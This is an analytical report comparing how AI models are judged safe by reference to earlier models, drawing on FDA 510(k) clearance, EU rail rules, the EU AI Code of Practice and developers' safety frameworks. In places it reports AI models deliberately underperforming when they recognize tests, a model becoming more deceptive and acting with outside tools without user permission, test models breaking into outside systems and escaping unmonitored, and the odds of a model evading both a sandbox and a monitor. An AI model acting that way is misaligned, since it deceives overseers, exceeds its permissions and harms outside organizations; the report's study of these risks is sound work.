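European railways have a stricter rule on old references. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company making a significant change to the railway, such as installing a new signaling system, may show that a hazard is acceptable by comparing the new system with a "reference system". The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, and its functions, interfaces and operating conditions must be similar to the new system's. It must also still qualify for approval in the country where the company is making the change, so an old signaling system that would no longer win approval cannot justify a new one, even if trains still use it. An independent body checks the company's risk assessment. For a model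 from before July 2025, the Code does not require such proof of safety, only that there are no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

#### Whether a chain can grow

A model released since the Code came out can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. If a developer assesses model A in full and then releases model B as similarly safe to A, without fully assessing B, it cannot use B as the reference for model C.

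The Code does not directly address whether the developer can use B as a reference, but its wording on references that lose their status suggests not. If A loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of B's full assessment. This implies that B's assessment was incomplete, most obviously because no outsider had tested the model. B would then not qualify as a reference unless the developer completed the missing parts.

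A developer could argue the opposite from Measure 1.2, which requires the full assessment before every release, with no exception for similarly safe models. If B is lawfully on the market, the argument goes, its developer must have done everything the Code required for it, and the AI Office has B's report.

The stricter reading is more convincing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of another part of the Code, interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. An assessment without external testing is hardly "full" in the ordinary sense. The Code's recitals also call for reading it in a way that helps assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of models with no external testing after the first would work against that aim.

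If the Code allows a chain of comparisons only one link long, the reference model acts like the fixed anchor in a series of drug trials. If it allows longer chains, small increases in risk could add up from one model to the next, as in a chain of 510(k) predicates.

#### When a reference loses its status

Ethicon's TVT kept its clearance after the ProteGen recall, but under the Code a developer must reconsider a model that depended on a failed reference. Within six months, the developer must either find another reference to which the model is similarly safe or apply all the duties it had previously skipped. The model is not automatically removed from the market.

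The Code does not list the events that end a model's status as a reference. Presumably a model loses that status when it no longer meets the conditions, for example because better tests reveal a dangerous ability. The developer again makes this judgment, and may learn of the problem late if the reference model belongs to another company.

Six months is a long time in AI development, but other duties can apply sooner. If a serious incident involving a "similar model" substantially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report within a reasonable time. The Code's definition of a similar model includes safe reference models. If the evidence shows that the new model's own risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withdraw it, or take other measures to make the risks acceptable before proceeding.

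#### Who makes the judgment

The developer chooses the reference model, selects and runs the benchmarks, and decides whether the new model passes. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but the developer does not need its approval before release. The AI Office normally receives the model report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to include the detailed justification for treating the model as similarly safe.

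In its reply to Harrison.ai's petition, the FDA said its records showed that experienced companies still had problems with their performance tests. An AI developer that has carried out one good assessment could likewise make mistakes in the next, and the Code does not require any outsider to check for them before release.

### How a riskier model could pass

#### Benchmarks

A light-weight benchmark may be a poor measure of danger. METR's template warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. Two models might answer the same share of questions about viruses, while one is much better at guiding a person through weeks of laboratory work. If the reference model already answers 97 percent of the questions correctly, the test also has little room to show an improvement. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should push developers to replace such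 tests, but the developers decide which benchmarks are relevant.

The new model must match or score below the reference model on every test, which gives the developer a reason to use few tests. Suppose the two models are equally capable, and chance alone determines which scores higher on each of five independent tests. With no allowance for error, the new model would pass all five about 3 percent of the time. A small allowance for error helps if the tests are long enough.

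#### Hidden abilities

A model could also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which Samwald and colleagues treat as a form of deception. Campos warned that such awareness could drastically reduce the value of evaluations. In a comparison, a deliberately lowered score would look like evidence of safety. The new model could then be exempted from the outside testing that might have revealed its real capabilities.

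The Code guards against this by requiring the developer to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which applies Appendix 3's rules on rigorous testing. These rules call for techniques that bring out a model's full abilities, such as extra training, better prompts and access to tools, and that reduce the risk of deception. Even if the benchmarks are light-weight, the developer must make a serious effort to get the best performance from the model.

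The developer also has to put similar effort into testing both models. If it spent months getting the best results from the reference model and only an afternoon on the successor, the successor could score lower despite being more capable. The Code does not expressly require the developer to test the two models side by side with the same methods, but that would be the fairest way to compare them. If a retrained model's score falls unexpectedly, the developer should investigate before relying on that score.

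#### Minor increases

The Code does not define a "minor" increase in capability or a "material" increase in risk. Unlike a company running a non-inferiority trial, an AI developer could decide that the difference is minor after seeing the scores.

Even a small improvement can matter if a task has many steps. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps, each of which must succeed, and the reference model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes the attack in about 12 percent of attempts, since $0.90^{20}\approx0.12$. A new model that gets each step right 93 percent of the time succeeds in about 23 percent, almost twice as often. These figures are invented, and a real attacker might be able to correct some errors, but the example shows why the developer has to consider the effect on risk separately from the change in score, as the Code requires. To do that, the developer needs some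 evidence about how benchmark performance relates to performance on the whole task.

### Guidance and use so far

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code and will review the Code at least every two years. The AI Office does not appear to have published any guidance on Appendix 2. Such guidance could settle whether a similarly safe model can serve as a reference and give examples of increases too large to count as minor. The signatories also discuss the Code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. Its third meeting covered forecasting and manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, and its fourth, on July 17, 2026, covered the use of real-world information in monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright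 transparency*.

No published model report appears to have relied on the rule either. Developers may still have used it, since those that do may not have to publish a summary. Researchers could trace hip implants and surgical meshes back through earlier devices because many of the FDA's public files name a device's predicates. For AI models, the AI Office may be the only outside body that knows which model served as the reference. It could publish the names of reference models and the risks they cover without revealing how the models work.

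## How AI developers judge a new model against earlier ones

AI developers had their own rules for retesting models before the European Code existed. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar safety frameworks. In its framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets the levels at which it will add safeguards, and explains which new models it will test. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The developer still writes the rules and can change them, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years.

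### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Until February 2026 Anthropic had a numerical trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model met this description in either of two cases:

- Its scores on automated tests in risky subjects had risen as much as if Anthropic had trained the older model with four times the computing power. Anthropic called this a fourfold increase in "effective compute".
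- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

If neither applied, "no further testing is necessary", although a senior officer could still order a full assessment. A full assessment was much more work because Anthropic had to map how people might misuse the model, test a version without its safety training, allow for the tools a real attacker would have, and forecast how far the results might improve before the next round.

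The two limits were closer together than they look. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(4.2\times2.8)}\approx0.56\text{ years}$$

or almost seven months. A company improving its models at the average speed would have done a full assessment about twice a year, however many models it released in between.

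The choice of reference model mattered more than the fourfold limit. Suppose a company releases four models in quick succession, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Measured from the last fully assessed model, the increases are 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1 times, so the fourth model needs a full assessment. If the company compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, every increase would be 1.5 times and no model would reach the limit. Anthropic's rule therefore had the kind of fixed reference that prevents drift in a series of drug trials, at least until the next full assessment changed the reference.

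Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In the model's system card, the report in which a developer publishes its safety tests, the company stated that Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so it did not need a new assessment. Anthropic reran automated tests anyway. These take little effort and can catch unexpected changes, but they don't include slower methods, such as trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help.

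Comparing a new model with an earlier one is reliable only if the earlier one was tested well. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy web page that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated any model. If it had, the error would have carried over to the assessment of every later model that relied on those results, much as an inflated first result carried through the simulated drug trials.

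### The rules now in force

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. Anthropic may assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. A small update doesn't need its own risk analysis, but the next Risk Report must cover it, so small changes can't add up unexamined for much more than six months.

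OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from two fixed thresholds for each dangerous ability. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger. The framework applies to any new or updated model that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address, including every frontier model the company plans to release.

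OpenAI runs automated tests on covered models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can accept the results or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If OpenAI makes a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model that fell below the High capability threshold, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to think the new version is significantly more capable. It also reuses safeguards and expects most releases to need few new ones.

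| | What calls for new work | Reference | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last fully assessed model | The whole assessment |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A significantly more capable public model; a report on all public models every 3–6 months | All models already analyzed in public | Analysis of similar models, if justified |
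| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | Fixed capability thresholds | Safeguards and, for versions derived from a model below High, usually the earlier finding |

Google DeepMind also uses fixed levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning" tests for dangerous abilities and a broader assessment in which the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added "tracked" capability levels in some areas. A commentary on this version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

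OpenAI's framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but the company can discover an unexpected increase only by testing the update or by watching what users do with it. Light testing is therefore most useful for the models that seem least likely to have become much more capable. METR's template for developers recommends light testing at every doubling of effective compute, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools, followed by a full assessment if the model has changed materially.

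### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

Developers are tempted to compare a new model with an earlier one when it has become hard to tell whether the new model has reached a fixed threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had not reached it. But the company said, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like.

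When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one. It published such a report for Opus 4.6, though it could have argued that the model was close enough to Opus 4.5 not to need one. Comparison with a predecessor determined which models got extra scrutiny, and the reference point stayed fixed at Opus 4.5.

OpenAI handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This was its first launch at that level. A company that applies the stronger safeguards whenever it is unsure has less need to argue about how similar two models are, but some users may face restrictions they did not need.

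### Three successors in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. In April 2026 the institute reported that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts.

Someone who expected Mythos Preview to perform like Opus 4.6 would have predicted that it would get about halfway through the attack. The difference matters because a completed attack can do far more damage than half of one. Anthropic's rules would not have exempted Mythos Preview from a new analysis, since a gain this large is hard to miss. The case mainly shows that an older model's results can quickly stop being a useful guide to the next model's performance.

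Ten attempts are also too few to make Mythos Preview a precise reference for later models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate is 30 percent and the next model's is 50 percent, a tester would need about 90 attempts with each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, according to the formula used earlier for a trial of DePuy's hip. With ten attempts each, the two models could easily look equivalent.

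OpenAI's cyber models changed just as fast. About seven months after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, the company designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, this means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI tested Astra against the fixed threshold instead of only comparing it with the previous release. If it had relied on that comparison alone, it might have expected another High model and reused its existing safeguards. This mistake would have mattered before release, because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence in August that Astra might be Critical, and further tests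 led to the designation on September 1. Seven months is not much longer than the six months that Anthropic once allowed between full assessments.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had already released. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was worse than the previous version in two ways, according to ABC Color's *OpenAI no lanzará su nuevo modelo de IA por problemas de seguridad* (2026). It was more deceptive, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe.

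GPT-6.1 Astra would have seemed fit for release based on its predecessor's record. Tests of dangerous abilities might also have missed the problem, because a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable. Anthropic's trigger for a separate analysis of a public model could miss such a change too, since it depends on capability alone. However, the company also examines models' behavior in its Risk Reports.

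OpenAI found the problem by testing both versions and comparing the results. Such comparisons are useful evidence, but it would have been wrong to assume that the new version would behave like the old one. Jain also described a trade-off that makes such reversals likely. OpenAI wants a model to stay within its instructions but not give up at the first obstacle, and training that improves one of these behaviors can weaken the other.

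### When a released model is found at fault

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that during an internal test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released at the time, so the incident raised doubts about both a current product and a future one.

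After Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, the FDA did not have to re-examine the meshes that had cited it. OpenAI, by contrast, changed how it handled later models. It paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of its work on Astra also had to wait for tighter security.

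OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the requirements that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors them in most settings, and requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by staff and then to public release. It also requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

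OpenAI's disclosure prompted a similar one from Anthropic. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The fault in the earlier models delayed some work but did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

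These breaches had at least two possible causes: the models had the ability and the tendency to attack real systems, and the test environments let them reach those systems. Fixing the environment keeps later models from repeating the breach during a test, but it does not change what they would do if they found another way out. A developer has to test each successor's behavior to learn that.

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted, but largely at their own discretion. Anthropic must discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards in its next Risk Report, and OpenAI promises to review safeguards that do not work as expected. Neither company's framework sets a deadline for reassessing later models after a fault in an earlier one, whereas the European Code sets a deadline for reassessing models that relied on a failed reference.

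An AI developer has an advantage over a maker of implants. When several of its models share a faulty filter, it can often repair the filter for all of them at once if they run on computers it controls. It cannot do this for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Rivals' models as the yardstick

A developer can also compare its model with what competitors already offer. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that assessors should consider the marginal risk of models whose parameters anyone can download, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology.

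Suppose one company lets anyone download a model that is good at finding software flaws. If a second company blocks its customers from using a similar ability, it will stop few attackers, since they can use the first model, but it will hinder engineers who want to find flaws and fix them. The second company might do more good by concentrating on what its model can do that the first cannot.

#### OpenAI's clause

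OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the framework appeared soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The timing does not prove that OpenAI wanted an excuse to do less. The framework's conditions are stricter than a promise to match the competition, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

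Competitors' models can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the protections that other companies use.

#### Anthropic's change in 2026

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to restrict the release and further training of a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what the company will do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

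Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

It still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

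- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

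*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. For less powerful models, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

The second commitment shows that comparison with rivals can raise standards as well as lower them, though raising them is harder. The commitment applies only if every relevant competitor has strong protections, so one careless competitor is enough to prevent it from applying. Anthropic also promises to try to match any significantly better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, but does not promise to delay a release to do so.

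The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. A footnote in the 2025 policy had already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. But that exception depended on a rival's misconduct, so it was much narrower than a policy that makes most pauses optional from the start.

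The new policy puts some limits on arguments from marginal risk. Anthropic must analyze the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and say so if it considers that risk significant, even if competitors pose similar risks. If it relies partly on a marginal-risk argument because the risk from the industry's models is high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. When the argument is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. The company can still accept a high level of risk under these rules, but it is harder to obscure that risk by reporting only a small increase.

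#### How standards could fall

Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. Small increases could add up across companies, as small losses can in a series of drug trials. If seven releases each raised the chance of a major AI-assisted attack by a tenth, the chance would almost double, although every developer could truthfully say its own model added little. Developers can't measure that chance precisely, which makes it even easier to call an increase small.

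OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's would slow such a decline. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. But if a third company released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, both could reduce theirs to just above that company's level.

The current industry standard is not demanding. Stelling and colleagues scored the written frameworks of 12 companies against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 51 percent. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they measure written commitments, not how carefully the companies work in practice.

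Standards can also rise. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its requirements and held back a finished model while its competitors continued to release theirs. A serious failure can evidently outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a time, but here the tightening came only after the harm had occurred.

The companies already measure a model's abilities against a fixed reference point. OpenAI decides whether a model gives a novice dangerous help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For the most advanced weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model therefore can't appear harmless merely because last year's models were already dangerous. But when the companies decide how strong their safeguards must be, they can still take their competitors' latest models into account.

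## Arguments over approving AI models as the FDA approves medical products

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and politicians have argued over whether a general-purpose AI model should need something like FDA approval before release. The main studies of the idea compare it to the approval of drugs or high-risk devices, not to 510(k) clearance. But developers release models in series, so a regulator that approved one model would soon have to decide how much of the review to repeat for the next.

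### Who has proposed or examined it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, models would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent auditors would check the results. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his testimony. It also quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who attacked FDA-style licensing as a recipe for technological stagnation. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. The study focuses on drugs, as the institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* explains.

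The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends that developers get a regulator's approval before they sell a foundation model. Its example is the FDA's process for Class III devices, the highest-risk class. The institute considers foundation models at least as complex and novel as these devices, and potentially as dangerous. In *An FDA for AI?*, an interview with Tech Policy Press, the institute's researchers argued that approval puts the burden of proof on the developer and lets the regulator learn about the product before the risk spreads.

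Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask what conditions approval regulation needs to work. They define it as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They doubt that the right conditions exist for AI yet but think those conditions could develop.

They discuss drugs and Class III devices but not 510(k). The omission matters because they describe a decision based on experiments done before sale as the main way the FDA regulates both drugs and devices. The FDA lets far more devices onto the market through 510(k), usually without clinical data. 510(k) can still count as approval regulation under their definition, since the FDA can demand tests and refuse a device, though it judges the results against a predicate.

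### What Washington has considered in 2026

In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a planned White House review of AI models to the FDA. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), the leaked draft order would have given the government access to advanced models for 90 days before launch. But companies could have declined, and one clause barred using the order as a basis for mandatory licensing or preclearance. President Trump postponed the signing on May 21 anyway, saying the order "could have been a blocker".

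The draft included neither the mandatory tests nor the veto in Carpenter and Ezell's definition. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, had already objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She compared such a review unfavorably with the clinical trials that the FDA requires for drugs.

In July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). In August the administration finished a voluntary framework under which it asks companies to share powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). More than a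 month later the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not tell how it treats a new version of a model the government has already seen.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a 2023 legislative framework. In May 2026, two former White House advisers, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, urged Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). An auditor can expose a false claim but, unlike the FDA, usually cannot stop a sale.

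Altman's current proposal is less specific than the agency he described in 2023. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed level of capability. They leave open who would enforce this and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

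### A product with no single use

A bone plate is sold to hold a broken forearm together, so a 510(k) reviewer can ask whether it does that. A general-purpose model can write software, explain chemistry and give medical advice, and its developer cannot list everything people will ask of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges this as a limit of its own proposal, since the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts.

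Carpenter and Ezell also argue that reviewers know much less about what can go wrong with an advanced AI model than with a drug. Many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to look for liver damage and have decades of statistics to help them. No one has comparable knowledge of advanced AI models, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Stress tests had a similar weakness before the 2008 financial crisis, because regulators did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

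The AI Now Institute suggests applying FDA-style review mainly to finished applications, where a reviewer can check whether the product does its job safely. The FDA already does this when it clears a radiology program. For the underlying models, the institute thinks financial regulation may be a better guide. Reviewing applications would not prevent the most serious misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use the general-purpose model directly.

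Another solution is to compare models by type of harm, as the European Code does. An assessor can test whether a new model gives more help with biological weapons than the old one without knowing what else customers use it for. This answers much of the objection, but only for harms that someone has thought to test for. The comparison also leaves out benefits. The FDA can accept a drug's side effects because the drug treats a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no single benefit to weigh against its risks.

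### Changes after release

Customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), connect it to tools, or build it into software that lets it work through long tasks. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can alter the risk, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell when it is dealing with a new product. The changes also make incident reports harder to use. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients with the same hip implant, but a regulator may learn little about one customized model from a report about another.

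Device makers also change their products, and the FDA does not review every change. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that AI developers document the changes they plan or can foresee. A regulator could review these in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans.

Such rules work while the developer controls the model. If anyone can download it, a stranger can fine-tune it without telling the developer or the regulator, so the developer has to consider before release what someone determined could turn it into. By exempting lower-cost open models, the White House framework therefore leaves some of the models that are hardest to correct after release outside its rules.

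Monitoring after release can help, but it is a poor substitute for review before release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has much less influence over companies once a product is on sale.

### Danger before release

An AI model can do damage before it is released, if someone steals it or it breaks out of a test. A drug that fails in development usually harms no one once it is abandoned. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had not yet released, so approval at the point of sale would have come too late.

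A regulator could step in earlier, as the FDA does when it requires a company to get permission before testing a new drug on people. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centers that host them. Regulators might be able to detect unreported runs because these need so much computing power, though detection would become harder if better methods reduced the amount needed.

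Comparison is less useful at this stage because the new model does not exist yet. An assessor can check that the developer will reuse its previous sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model. But that sandbox may have contained the earlier model only because the model could not find a way out, so the developer has to keep checking the sandbox as the new model learns. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI told its teams after the Hugging Face attack to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation was false.

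### Small changes with large effects

The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that foundation models' abilities and behavior can change suddenly and unpredictably. Two models with the same design and similar training data may therefore differ in ways that matter for safety. Carpenter and Ezell mention that a regulator might not count a model as new if its design and data closely match those of an existing one, but exempting a model on that basis would be risky.

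This is a good argument against judging models by how their developers made them, but not against comparing their performance. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through such a comparison. A developer can reuse the old tests, the scoring method and the decision about how much risk is acceptable, but it still has to produce new results, including for behavior that it did not expect to change.

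Choosing which models to test fully is also difficult. OpenAI suggests basing its proposed levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If a regulator used perplexity alone, a model could become much more dangerous without triggering a review.

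### Models that recognize a test

An AI model, unlike a bone plate, might behave better in testing than in use, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could encourage this. The problem affects every assessment based on a model's behavior, so it does not by itself favor absolute assessment over comparison.

Comparison would still work if both models hid their abilities to the same degree. But a more capable model may also be better at recognizing tests, and so hide more of its ability. Suppose the old model could answer 40 percent of a set of dangerous questions but answers only 38 percent in the test, while the new one could answer 55 percent but answers only 39. The developer would see a rise of one point when the real rise was 15, and the new model would look safer than it is.

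Assessors can reduce the problem by using other kinds of evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings and records of its behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI now recommends tracking whether models realize they are being tested and setting a limit beyond which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Apollo Research, an outside organization, is also examining whether OpenAI's training encourages models to work secretly against the company and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect this.

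### The cost of reviewing every version

Apollo's assessment will take six people four months, or 24 person-months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If a developer released six models a year and each needed a study of this size, it would take 12 people working full time to answer one group of questions about one company. If four of the six models were similar enough to an assessed one to skip the study, four people could do the work.

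Apollo's project is a pilot, not a review of a particular release, so this is only a rough indication of the cost. But qualified evaluators are scarce. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no similar workforce exists for AI. If evaluators have to review every version in full, they may do all the reviews badly. A sound comparison rule could let them spend their time on what is new.

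Relying on an old model's results saves work, but it also gives a developer less reason to investigate the new one. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would collect for its own decision. According to the AI Now Institute, one of the FDA's main achievements is that the need for approval led companies to find out how their drugs worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns, however, that expensive reviews could keep smaller companies out of the market, and it suggests a simpler process for those with few users.

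### Safety cases

A developer can also argue directly that a system is safe enough, without comparing it to an earlier one, by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to the development of AI models as well as their release.

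Suppose a company wants to train a model to find security flaws in software. Its main claim is that the training run will not damage outside systems. It supports this with three further claims, each with its own evidence:

- The model cannot leave its sandbox. Security staff and the company's best existing models have tried to break out and failed.
- A monitor would catch an attempt to escape. It detected nearly all the staged attempts in a trial.
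- The training does not reward such attempts. Staff have checked the tasks and the scoring.

A critic can see what each piece of evidence is meant to prove and how the claims fit together. Say the sandbox would fail in one of every 100 serious attempts, and the monitor would miss one in 20. If the two failures are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed is

$$0.01\times0.05=0.0005$$

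or one in 2,000. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox may also know how to evade the monitor. If it always did both, the chance would be one in 100, or 20 times as high. The company therefore needs evidence that the two safeguards do not fail together. It must also justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, because the structure of the argument does not supply one.

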